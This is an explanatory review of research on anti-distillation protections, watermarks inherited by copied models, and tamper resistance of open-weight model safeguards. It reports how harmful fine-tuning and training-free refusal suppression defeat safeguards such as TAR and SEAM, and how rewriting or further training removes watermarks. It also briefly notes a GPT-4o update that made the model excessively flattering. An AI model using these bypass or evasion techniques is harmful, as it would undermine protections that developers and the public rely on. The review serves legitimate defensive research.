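Newer methods try to harm the student without producing obvious nonsense. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues proposed one such method, CALA, in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (October 2026). CALA leaves the teacher unchanged and adds an adapter, a small network that corrects the teacher's token scores.

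To train the adapter, the researchers temporarily shift a proxy's weights in the direction that makes the proxy worse at predicting the teacher's traces. The adapter learns to move the teacher's probabilities towards those of the worsened proxy, mostly at positions where the proxy's predictions are uncertain and only among tokens to which the proxy gives high probability. Other parts of the training keep the adapted teacher close to the original. When protection and quality conflict, the procedure gives more weight to protection so that preserving quality doesn't cancel it.

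The company no longer needs the proxy once it has trained the adapter. A batch of answers took 31.5 seconds to generate with CALA, compared with 25.8 for the unprotected teacher and 89.2 with antidistillation sampling. An AI judge also found CALA's traces more fluent.

Dao and colleagues then tested a learner that discards the 20% of traces its original model predicts least accurately. The table gives the student's accuracy on GSM8K at four strengths.

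| Teacher's accuracy | CALA, all traces | CALA, filtered | Antidistillation sampling, all traces | Antidistillation sampling, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 90% | 55.5% | 56.4% | 61.0% | 59.6% |
| About 84% | 50.8% | 54.0% | 55.7% | 56.7% |
| About 79% | 47.3% | 51.8% | 50.4% | 50.0% |
| About 65% | 34.2% | 44.6% | 38.6% | 41.3% |

CALA protected better than antidistillation sampling at every strength when the student trained on all the traces. When the student filtered the traces first, CALA did better only at the two weaker settings. At the strongest setting, this simple step let the student regain more than 10 points. The figures come from single training runs, so differences of one or two points mean little.

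Fluent traces can still contain bad reasoning. The researchers checked 50 GSM8K traces from each method, with the teacher about equally accurate under both, and found that 36 traces from CALA and 31 from antidistillation sampling were strictly valid. The difference could easily be due to chance. Some of the invalid traces presumably reflect the teacher's ordinary mistakes, but a customer who reads the reasoning to check an answer would often find errors with either method.

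Dao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test learners who paraphrase the traces or use a second model to check them. The filtering result suggests that learners who do more than discard traces might recover more accuracy.

### Removing the reasoning

A company can also withhold information instead of disguising it. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine settings of simple protections, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. The student was trained passively, on the teacher's replies to 10,000 questions about maths, programming and general topics, each asked once. The table shows how well the student did under the strongest version of each protection.

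| Protection | Maths (MATH-500) | Programming (HumanEval+) | Conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 |
| Paraphrasing the answers | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 |
| Replacing 30% of answers with wrong ones | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 |
| Cutting answers off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 |
| Removing the reasoning | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 |

Removing the reasoning was the only change that did much damage, and it did so only in maths. Jiang suggests that code still teaches a student how to solve a problem because the code itself contains the solution. Wrong answers made the student slightly worse at conversation but hardly affected its other skills.

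The student had already been trained to follow instructions before the experiment, so part of its ability came from that training, which no change to the teacher's answers could undo. Jiang also notes that the two models belong to the same family, which may have made distillation easier.

Removing the reasoning also reduced the teacher's maths score from 78.4% to 12.6%. If the filter had deleted only the working after the teacher had reached its answers, the score should have stayed about the same. The filter may therefore have damaged or removed many of the answers too, in which case the student's drop to 31.4% is partly due to bad answers as well as missing reasoning.

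Ma and colleagues' trace rewriting reduced the student's accuracy much further without making the teacher less accurate. After the teacher completes its answer, a second model, gpt-oss-120b, rewrites it to make it less useful for training. To find good instructions for the rewriter, the researchers had a model propose several, trained proxy students on the resulting traces and recorded how far their accuracy fell. The model used these scores to propose better instructions, and the cycle repeated.

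On GSM8K, the best instructions lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 57.7% to 8.6%. The accuracy of the answers that customers received rose from 88.8% to 91.6%, because the rewriter corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. Ma and colleagues also used rewriting to plant watermarks that they could later detect in students.

One adaptive learner paraphrased the rewritten traces before training, and a second gave more weight to the key steps in each trace. Both produced worse students than a passive learner did, which seemed to show that the protection was unusually robust.

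Allouah and colleagues found a simpler explanation in the GSM8K training data that Ma and colleagues had published. The rewriting had shortened the median trace from 240 words to 2, and 72% of the rewritten traces had at most five words. A two-word trace can hardly contain more than the final answer, although Ma and colleagues describe their rewriting as preserving meaning and coherence.

The student's accuracy fits this explanation. In a separate experiment, Allouah and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K questions with final answers but no reasoning, and it reached 3.4%, lower than the 8.6% after rewriting. If the traces no longer contained the key steps, paraphrasing the traces or giving those steps extra weight could not help the adaptive learners.

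Such short answers may suit customers who only want a correct result, but they don't help a student who wants an explanation or an engineer who has to check a calculation. They also may not completely stop a rival model from learning, because, as Jiang points out, correct final answers can help train it to produce its own reasoning. Ma and colleagues tested only ordinary fine-tuning and left other kinds of distillation to future work.

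### Deleting selected sentences

Hartman and colleagues tried to remove less. Their method, TARS (April 2026), deletes up to 30 sentences from a finished trace. It looks for "thought anchors", sentences that strongly influence the rest of the reasoning, by using the teacher's attention heads, the parts of the network that determine which earlier words affect the current one. Some heads repeatedly attend to the same few sentences, and TARS gives those sentences high scores.

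It first deletes sentences that express doubt, such as "Wait, I made a mistake", then those that state plans or check earlier steps. It keeps the problem's set-up and the final answer, so the teacher's accuracy doesn't change. Hartman and colleagues found that distillation made a student's attention focus on more of the same sentences as the teacher's, so they had reason to think that removing these sentences would hurt a student's training.

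Students generally became less accurate as TARS deleted more, but the quality of the text also fell. An AI judge rated the GSM8K traces for coherence, fluency and completeness. The original traces averaged 4.89, and the average fell to 4.68 with up to 5 deletions, 3.12 with up to 10, 1.73 with up to 15 and 1.06 with up to 30. The MATH traces are longer, and their average fell less, from 4.62 to 2.56 at the heaviest setting.

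Hartman and colleagues designed TARS to be hard to detect, because a learner who recognises altered traces can discard them. They found that antidistillation sampling leaves obvious signs of alteration. One altered trace contained the phrase "fiber fiber Aldo drinks fiber", and on average about 59% of a trace had no meaningful content. On MATH, TARS traces were closer in meaning to the originals, at least at similar levels of quality.

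TARS was easier to detect by another common measure, which is how well a separate language model predicts the text. GSM8K traces with up to 30 deletions were 6.8 times as hard to predict as the originals, while traces altered by antidistillation sampling were about as easy to predict as the originals, or easier. Repetition is easy to predict, so a learner might need one test for TARS and another for antidistillation sampling.

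Hartman and colleagues tested an adaptive learner that asked each question four times and kept the longest reply, since it might have fewer deletions. This didn't help against TARS and sometimes made the student worse, while a similar approach did help against antidistillation sampling. The result makes sense, since TARS edits every reply. The test doesn't show how a student would do after reinforcement learning, which may not need complete traces.

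### Summaries of hidden reasoning

Several large developers already hide their models' full reasoning and show customers a summary. The summary gives customers some idea of how the model reached its answer and prevents learners from simply copying the trace. Javaheri and colleagues note that summaries can also keep sensitive details, such as passwords, from leaking.

Summaries still contain enough to learn from. Javaheri and colleagues compared students trained on summaries and final answers with students trained on the full reasoning of an openly available teacher. The students trained on summaries were less accurate after distillation, but the difference almost disappeared on the harder maths problems after reinforcement learning. They found the same pattern with commercial models. Allouah and colleagues also found that summaries improved a student, even without reinforcement learning,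 though less than full traces did.

These results suggest a limit that applies to other protections too. A summary that explains the important steps to a customer also gives a student useful hints about them. The company can leave out more, but then the customer also learns less.

### Small students and mathematics

The students in these experiments had between 0.5 billion and 7 billion weights, and the largest teachers, apart from the commercial models, had about 14 billion. Companies that distil leading models probably train much larger students. Ma and colleagues found that more capable students lost more accuracy from rewritten traces, so protection might work better against large students. But large students also start with more knowledge, and their developers can afford more reinforcement learning.

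Most of the experiments also used mathematics, where a learner can check every final answer. This makes it easy to repeat failed questions and reward correct attempts. Both are harder with essays or open-ended advice, so a learner may recover less there. Programming is closer to mathematics because tests can show whether code works. In Jiang's experiment, none of the nine protections had much effect on programming.

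CALA's results outside mathematics were mixed. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, it had only a small advantage over other methods, and antidistillation sampling, at its strongest setting, reduced the student's accuracy the most. Javaheri and colleagues expect that learners can also distil long programming tasks, because a model working on its own produces many intermediate results, but they did not test this.

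### Looking at more than one answer

Javaheri and colleagues argue that changing individual answers can't solve the problem, because a researcher and a rival may ask for the same proof, and leaving out a step harms both. A company can sometimes refuse questions on a whole subject, as Anthropic did when it blocked Claude Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity questions. According to Anthropic, this stopped a rival from using Claude to improve its own model in that field. But few companies could refuse all questions about mathematics or programming.

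They recommend looking for patterns across many questions instead. An attempt to build a training set is hard to detect from a single request for a proof, but it may show up across thousands of similar requests. Learners have responded to this monitoring by spreading their questions over many accounts in different places. The published reports suggest that companies usually recognise a campaign only after the learner has the answers.

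In 2026, Diao and colleagues proposed a way to make extra accounts less useful. As Hartman and colleagues describe it, the teacher uses the same random choices when different accounts ask similar questions. Each customer still gets answers of normal quality, but a learner that combines answers from many accounts gets less variety than it would if the random choices were independent.

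## Do watermarks that pass into a copied model survive further training?

A company that can't stop rivals from training on its model's answers may still be able to prove that they did. If it watermarks the answers, a student model trained on them still learns from them but also picks up a faint trace of the watermark. In the broadest removal tests so far, the trace survived short runs of reinforcement learning. It mostly disappeared from the student's text after fine-tuning on other data, or when the answers were rewritten before training.

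### How a student inherits a watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a mark based on small preferences between tokens. Before the teacher picks a token, a formula combines a secret key with the preceding tokens and puts part of the vocabulary on a "green list". The teacher then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. The list changes with the preceding tokens and looks random to anyone without the key, but the company can rebuild it and count the green tokens in a text:

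z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

*T* is the number of tokens, *G* is the number of green tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. The z-score is how many standard deviations *G* is above the average for unmarked text. Suppose γ is one half and a 200-token answer has 130 green tokens. Unmarked text would average 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so z is about 4.2. Unmarked text scores that high about once in 90,000 times.

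A student picks up some of these preferences without the key. If the key puts "equals" on the green list after "the total", the student's training data contains "the total equals" more often than "the total is", and the student learns to write it. It learns only the preferences for phrases that recur there, so its mark is much fainter than the teacher's. If 52% of its tokens are green, a 200-token answer has a z-score of only 0.6, but 10,000 tokens have a z-score of 4. The company therefore needs a lot of the student's text, and it should count repeated phrases only once because they aren't independent evidence.

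In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues named this effect radioactivity, after the radioactive data that Sablayrolles and colleagues had used with images. They could tell with high confidence when someone had fine-tuned a model on watermarked text, but in the most realistic conditions this was difficult without a watermark. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis on the same work, reports a p-value of one in 100,000 with no more than 5% of the fine-tuning data marked.

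### Choosing tokens that students learn

A green list raises the probability of sensible and absurd tokens alike. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, concentrated the changes on tokens that a student is likely to learn. They adapted the calculation behind antidistillation sampling, using it to strengthen the mark in the student instead of making the student less accurate. The teacher's score for each token *x* changes by a chosen strength λ times:

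Δ(x) = q(x) × (1 − L) if x is green, or −q(x) × L if it is not

Here *q*(*x*) is the probability that a proxy student gives the token, and *L* is the total probability it gives to green tokens. Suppose the proxy gives "so" 60%, "then" 39% and the irrelevant word "fiber" 1%. If "so" and "fiber" are green, *L* is 0.61, and the values are +0.23 for "so", −0.24 for "then" and +0.004 for "fiber". An ordinary green list would raise "fiber" as much as "so".

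Xu and colleagues trained 100 student models on watermarked maths answers and 100 on unmarked ones, then tested them using only the text they produced. At a threshold that flagged none of the unmarked students, they detected 55% of the marked ones, compared with 24% for an ordinary green-list watermark. With only 100 unmarked students, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%.

The mark also made the teacher less accurate. The marked teacher answered 67% of the questions correctly, while the same model without protection reached about 89% in tests by Ma and colleagues. Xu and colleagues expect companies to mark only answers to customers they suspect of distillation. Xu's team tested students trained on a mixture of marked and unmarked answers, but not learners who paraphrased the answers or trained the student further.

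### Planted facts and habits

Ma and colleagues planted a meaningless fact instead of a statistical preference, using a rewriting model to add an equation such as "x137 = 666" to 10% of the teacher's traces. To test a suspected copy, the company enters "x137 =" and checks whether the model outputs "666". With five queries, this test detected the mark 98 to 100% of the time in two students and 55% in a third, with no false alarms. With 20 queries, it detected the mark at least 99% of the time in all three, with false-alarm rates of 0 to 2%. These rates come from repeated tests of each student, so they don't show how much results would vary between separately trained students. In another version, the student learned to say that its teacher was a Canada goose.

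In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) used a habit as the watermark. Hidden instructions made the teacher model end 91% of its answers with a question about the user's situation. Students from three model families, trained on these answers, did the same in 81%, 74% and 41% of theirs. When only about a fifth of the training answers had such a question, the students asked one in 16 to 32% of their answers, compared with less than 2% for students trained on unmarked answers. Twenty people who chatted with marked and unmarked versions of the teacher rated them about equally, although the study was designed only to rule out a difference of a full point on a five-point scale.

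The percentages for students are shares of answers, so they don't show how many copied models a company would catch at a given false-alarm rate. Yang and colleagues used students that hadn't yet been trained as assistants, because assistants may already have similar habits. For the same reason, a chatbot's frequent follow-up questions would be weak evidence of copying.

### Comparing the suspect with decoy keys

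Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, tested for a statistical mark without counting green tokens. They found that training on text marked with a particular key also shifts a student's weights in a direction specific to that key. A company usually can't see a rival's weights, so the test estimates this direction from text:

1. Collect answers from the suspect, and new answers from the teacher using the real key and 999 decoy keys that the company has never used for customers.
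2. For each set of answers, compute how a small separate model would have to change its weights to make those answers more likely.
3. Remove the directions that are common among unmarked models, which mostly reflect the task and ordinary language.
4. Rank the 1,000 keys by how closely their directions match the suspect's.

The p-value is the real key's rank divided by 1,000, so it is 0.001 if the real key ranks first and 0.01 if nine decoys match better.

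The table shows the share of 1,200 students, from 24 starting models, that this test and the 2024 token-counting test each detected. The company can choose which tokens to favour based on the preceding one, two or three tokens. Longer sequences recur less often, which makes the inherited mark harder to find.

| Preceding tokens used | Decoy test, 5% false alarms | Decoy test, 0.1% false alarms | Token counting, 5% false alarms | Token counting, 0.1% false alarms |
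|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 92% | 79% | 71% | 29% |
| Two | 86% | 66% | 52% | 12% |
| Three | 80% | 45% | 20% | 1.3% |

Chang and colleagues say that the test mostly missed student models that had failed to learn maths, so a student could escape detection only by not learning the skill. But one of their students, Qwen3-8B-Base, reached 87% accuracy on school maths problems after distillation, and with three preceding tokens the test detected it only 24% of the time at a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

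With three preceding tokens, the test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training answers carried the mark. At the 0.1% level, it never detected students distilled on maths when the researchers questioned them about programming or general topics. The main results also depend on giving the suspect the background instructions that the learner used in training. With different instructions, the detection rate for one kind of student fell from 88% to 45%. A learner can also make the teacher's choice of tokens less random, if the company offers that setting, which reduced the same detection rate from 88% to 22%.

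Chang and colleagues then tried to remove the mark. The next table shows how often the decoy test still detected it at a 5% false-alarm rate, so a result near 5% is no better than chance.

| Change made by the learner | One preceding token | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild rewriting of the answers | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate rewriting | 33% | 15% | 5% |
| Aggressive rewriting | 13% | 15% | 0% |
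| Further fine-tuning on maths in eight languages | 33% | 27% | 21% |
| Further fine-tuning on code and science | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 100% | 100% | 100% |

### Rewriting the answers before training

In the rewriting tests, a Qwen model reworded the teacher's reasoning and kept the final answers. The learner didn't need the key, or even to know that there was a mark. With rewriting, the students' average accuracy on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, was above 77% at every strength, compared with 68 to 69% without it.

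Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, had already removed inherited marks thoroughly by training the student on paraphrases of the teacher's answers that targeted the watermark. They also hid the mark after training by applying the watermark's rules in reverse whenever the student generates text. This preserved what the student had learned and took little computing power, but it doesn't change the student's weights, so it would be of little use to someone who releases the model for others to run. They also found that marks from several teachers can interfere with one another in the same student.

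Ma and colleagues' planted equation survived three attempts to remove it: paraphrasing the traces, deleting the three tokens on either side of every equals sign, and applying a method designed to remove statistical watermarks. All three made the student worse at maths, and Ma and colleagues concluded that any change strong enough to weaken the mark substantially would also destroy the reasoning the student was meant to learn.

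Chang and colleagues' results contradict that conclusion for statistical marks. The paraphraser may explain part of the difference, since Ma and colleagues used Parrot, a tool from 2021. They also assumed that the learner did not know what the mark looked like. A learner who searched for odd repetitions might easily find an equation that appears in a tenth of all answers, whatever the question, but Ma and colleagues did not test this.

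Yang and colleagues paraphrased only the users' questions before sending them to the teacher, which lowered the share of the teacher's answers that ended with a question from 91% to 60%. They did not test a learner who rewrites the teacher's responses, and they call this the most pressing gap in their work. They expect that a single instruction or a simple filter could remove a question that ends every answer.

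### Further fine-tuning

A developer might well fine-tune a distilled maths model on other subjects without trying to hide anything. In Chang and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on 1,900 examples of code and science reduced detection to about chance. Part of the mark remained detectable when they used 1,206 examples of maths in several languages instead. Both kinds of training raised accuracy on GSM8K by 1 to 7 points, but the code and science examples lowered it by 1 to 4 points on a harder maths test.

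Chang and colleagues argue that the mark remains in the weights even when it no longer shows in the text. They support this with a second test, which requires access to the weights and still detected at least 92% of these students with a 5% false-alarm rate. But this test used the exact answers the students had trained on. In the paper's appendix, they concede that the result shows the students still remember those answers, not that the watermark survives. On new questions, detection rates fell by 41 to 87 percentage points.

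The second test could still help a company that kept a record of the answers it sold to a suspect, if the suspect releases its model's weights. The test is much less reliable if the suspect rewrote the answers before training on them. After moderate rewriting, it detected only 53 to 55% of students when the researchers used the teacher's original answers.

### Reinforcement learning

The mark survived reinforcement learning on maths problems, logic puzzles and instruction following. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the decoy test detected every student in all three experiments. At 0.1%, it detected 50 to 53% of the students whose mark was based on three preceding tokens, the hardest version to detect. Each experiment had at most 20 students for each version of the mark.

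These runs changed the students very little. Their weights moved about 10 to 100 times less than in the fine-tuning experiments, and average accuracy on GSM8K never changed by more than 2.4 points. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether a watermark would survive if a company used reinforcement learning heavily after distillation. Xu, Ma, Yang and their colleagues did not test reinforcement learning or further fine-tuning on other data.

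### What is a detection worth?

Usually only the company that owns the key, or someone it authorizes, can check for a mark. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes one in commercial use, in which the key and the preceding few words settle choices that would otherwise be left to an ordinary random number. The watermark can influence few choices in code and arithmetic, where often only one token is right, although rivals may want to copy these skills.

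Anthropic introduced Claude's watermark to comply with European rules on identifying AI-generated text, but a student model could inherit a mark of this kind. The watermark is a version of SynthID, a method from Google DeepMind. When Chang and colleagues used SynthID with an openly available teacher model, the decoy test detected 78 to 100% of student models, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, only selected organizations can use Anthropic's detector so far, including regulators, police, journalists, researchers and some business customers. Anthropic warns that a mark in a text is "not fully conclusive", since Claude may only have edited or translated someone else's work. Similarly, a mark in a student model can show that its developer used marked text, but the developer may have bought that text without knowing where it came from.

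The value of a detection also depends on how many models the company checks. Suppose it tests 1,000 models, ten of which are copies, and its watermark uses the three preceding tokens. Given Chang and colleagues' rates, at the 5% level it would catch eight copies and falsely accuse about 50 other developers. At the 0.1% level, it would catch four or five and falsely accuse about one.

Someone could also forge a watermark. A student model that inherits a watermark produces watermarked text, so its owner could publish text that seems to come from the teacher model. Xu and colleagues note that inheritance makes such forgery feasible, and Yang and colleagues cite DITTO, a 2026 method that forges watermarks through distillation. If another developer trained a model on the forged text, that model might carry the watermark too.

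A dishonest accuser could also exploit the decoy test by trying 1,000 keys on an innocent model and claiming that whichever ranked first was the real key. To make a detection credible, a company would have to register its key with an independent party before testing any model.

A company that correctly detects its watermark in a copied model can close the developer's accounts or try to enforce its terms of service, but none of this makes the model less capable.

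## Do safeguards built into a model's weights resist retraining any better?

Safeguards added after a language model has learned dangerous material mostly fail once someone retrains the model long enough or in a slightly different way. Filtering the material out of the training data has worked better. Models built this way withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining, while independent testers have undone other safeguards within several hundred. But filtering seems to work only for factual knowledge, and it doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone includes with a question.

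### Protecting the model instead of the data

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer usually trains it to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can retrain it to comply. Tamper resistance is how well safeguards survive such retraining. Here the developer is the protector, and the learner is whoever retrains the model.

People who protect photos control the learner's data but have to guess which model will train on it. An AI developer knows which model the learner will start from, so it needs no surrogate, but it has to guess the learner's data and training settings. It also wants to prevent only some kinds of learning. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) say a good safeguard must slow harmful retraining, preserve the model's ordinary abilities, work against harmful examples the developer didn't have, and leave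 the model easy to train for harmless tasks.

Model weights, like pictures posted online, can't be recalled once they are released. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after an update had made the model excessively flattering. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI couldn't have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month.

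The larger difficulty is that the model may already know what the developer wants to keep from people. Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict huge amounts of text. Refusal training comes later and changes the model much less. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that harmful fine-tuning succeeds because safety training relies on small, localized structures instead of reorganizing the model deeply. In a 2023 experiment cited in *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025), fine-tuning on ten harmful examples undid the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents.

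### Rehearsing the retraining

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which rehearses harmful retraining before the release. It starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and solves this problem:

minimize over θ: λ₁ × the average over simulated attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

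θ is the model's weights, and attack(θ) is the weights after a short run of harmful retraining. L_TR is low when the retrained model still fails at the harmful task, and L_retain is low when the original model keeps its ordinary abilities. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these two losses.

In each of TAR's 750 rounds, the developer retrains copies of the model on dangerous material for 64 steps and measures how well they perform. The developer then adjusts the original so that copies retrained the same way would perform worse. Calculating exactly how each adjustment would affect a copy 64 steps later would take a great deal of compute, so TAR treats the retraining as a fixed shift of the weights.

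Tamirisa and colleagues tried the obvious choice for L_TR, which is to make the retrained copy's error as large as possible. The error rose sharply during the first few steps of retraining and then fell again. Making the copy's predictions as uncertain as possible was more successful and eventually worked for the whole rehearsal.

"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested a safeguard called TAR on Llama-3-8B. The test used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that serves as a proxy for knowledge about weapons. The unprotected model answered 70.5% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. With TAR, it answered 28.1% correctly before retraining and an average of 35.2% across 26 kinds of retraining, which lasted 500 steps by default. Models with four other safeguards scored between 61% and 66% after retraining.

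TAR also lowered scores on unrelated subjects by 10.6 points on average. It was much less effective at preserving refusals. After retraining, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that protection was weaker against some kinds of retraining they had not simulated when training the model.

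### Turning harmful representations into noise

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns it into new lists of numbers, called representations. Rosati and colleagues argued that ordinary safety training leaves the representations of harmful text intact and only steers the model around them. Their method, RepNoise, tries to remove the useful information by minimizing:

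loss = L_harmless + α × L_noise − β × L_harmful

The first term preserves performance on harmless text. L_noise measures how far the representations of harmful text are from random noise. The minus sign in front of L_harmful makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers.

They then retrained a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model on 10,000 harmful questions and answers. An automated classifier scored its answers from 0 (harmless) to 1. Without protection, the score rose from 0.05 to at least 0.72. With RepNoise, it reached only 0.12 or 0.13, and the model's ordinary abilities hardly changed. The safeguard gave no protection when they kept the first ten layers fixed while adding it, which suggests that the method has to change the model deeply.

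The same paper reports that faster training or more data can be enough to defeat it. Harmful questions from a different collection can also defeat it, and a developer can't expect a stranger's data to resemble its own.

### Making harmful retraining ruin the model

Wang, Zhu and Wang's method, SEAM, lets the harmful retraining proceed but tries to make it destroy the model's other abilities. It shapes the weights so that the gradient for harmful text points in the opposite direction to the gradient for ordinary text. A small training step of size η on harmful text then has this side effect:

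change in ordinary loss ≈ −η × (g_harmful · g_ordinary)

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradients are (2, −1) for harmful text and (−2, 2) for ordinary text. A training step of 0.1 on the harmful text lowers the harmful loss by about 0.5. It also raises the ordinary loss by about 0.6, because multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding gives −6. SEAM also pushes the model away from harmful answers beforehand, so retraining takes more steps and does more damage along the way.

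On four general benchmarks, a Llama 2 model averaged 50.8% with SEAM and 51.6% without it. After the most intensive harmful retraining in the main test, the SEAM model's average fell below 30%, close to guessing on some of the benchmarks. After gentler retraining, the model was still useful and mostly harmless. Wang, Zhu and Wang tested SEAM against several adaptive learners, but they left it to later work to test attacks designed to teach a specific harmful task while preserving the model's other abilities.

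### Retraining by other researchers

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-tested RepNoise and TAR within months of their publication. According to *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), repeating the retraining with different random choices or modest changes to the set-up overturned the original conclusions. The 2024 paper cautioned against relying too heavily on such methods "in their current state". Hönig and colleagues found a similar weakness in Glaze when they swapped its fine-tuning script.

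The broadest test since then is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), which covers 21 models and nine kinds of tampering. For each combination, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, a ruined model could count as a successful attack. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly a model complied with harmful requests.

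Every model's worst score was above 0.74. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published safeguards, and TAR did best among them, lowering the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. But the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected model. About 0.08 of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

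Hossain and colleagues also added seven safeguards to three models. On the two models trained to follow instructions, four of the safeguards changed average harmfulness after malicious tampering by at most 0.04 compared with the unprotected models. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

The strength of the attack explains part of the gap between these results and the original claims. The researchers tuned a safeguard called Booster for a much shorter retraining run in which only 2% of the data was harmful, and it cut one model's harmfulness in that run from 0.56 to 0.07. The same tuning barely helped against full-strength retraining.

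Zloczower and colleagues isolated one part of attack strength, the length of training. They applied six safeguards to four models and retrained each protected model at three speeds, with three passes through the same harmful examples. All 72 runs left the model more harmful than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Comparing protected models with unprotected ones is more informative than looking for a rise since release, because a safeguard could have prevented most of the harm even where there was a rise. On Llama-3.1 at the fastest setting, the safeguards made practically no difference. The six protected models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected one ended at 0.528.

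One combination of model and safeguard resisted retraining. The model Zephyr, protected by the safeguard VAA, never scored above 0.069. But its general ability started at 0.425, against 0.664 for the unprotected version, and a longer attack might still succeed. On another model protected by VAA, harmful retraining cut ability from 0.455 to 0.255, which left the model more harmful but much less useful.

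Zloczower and colleagues attribute the failures to what each method relies on, which is either that the model will change only slightly, that the attack will resemble a short simulated one, or that a link the developer trained in between harmful and ordinary learning will hold. Nothing enforces the protection after release, and whoever retrains the model decides how long to train. They mean their explanation to cover TAR, RepNoise and SEAM too, but those were not among the six methods they tested.

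### Getting past the safeguard without retraining

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested whether these safeguards can be bypassed without any training. They applied TAR and SEAM to several models, then used two known methods of suppressing refusals. The table shows how often an 8-billion-weight Llama model gave harmful answers before and after they used the more effective method.

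| Set of harmful requests | No added safeguard | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

These figures count a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the method worked. With a single variant chosen in advance, the BeaverTails rate was still 58% for SEAM but only 6% for TAR. TAR held up better, but it is unclear by how much, because the paper reports TAR's HarmBench rate with all 96 variants as 33% in one place and 77% in its breakdown by number of variants. Kuo and colleagues also rehearsed at most 16 steps of retraining when they built their TAR models, fewer than the original 64. Both safeguards generally made the models worse at following ordinary instructions.

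A method that teaches the model nothing can't have supplied the harmful answers. The knowledge must have been in the model all along.

### Hidden knowledge and absent knowledge

Suppose a model has learned 1,000 dangerous facts and refuses to state any of them. Someone retrains it on 50 examples of answering questions about them. The examples teach it to answer instead of refusing, and this applies to the other 950 facts too. If the model had never learned the facts, the same examples would teach it at most those 50, plus whatever it could infer from them. Whoever retrained it would have to find the rest and teach them to the model.

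Hidden knowledge is therefore easy to recover, and a test of the released model may miss it, just as accuracy tests of distilled students missed abilities that reinforcement learning later brought out. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier description of fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath.

To separate the two cases, they also compared two groups of models. One had learned about dangerous biology and then received circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text. The other had never seen most of the relevant material. The researchers fine-tuned both on unrelated Wikipedia text, which could not have taught them the answers. The first group's scores on dangerous biology quickly recovered, while the second group's did not change.

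### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues built the second group by filtering the pretraining data. Software flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list compiled from papers on dangerous biology. The stricter version discarded all the flagged documents, about 8% of the total. In the last part of training, a milder version kept flagged documents that a small classifier labeled harmless. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

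The resulting models, with 6.9 billion weights each, did as well as an unfiltered model on general benchmarks but no better than guessing on one version of the WMDP biology questions. The researchers then retrained them on the material the filter was meant to exclude, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with safeguards added later.

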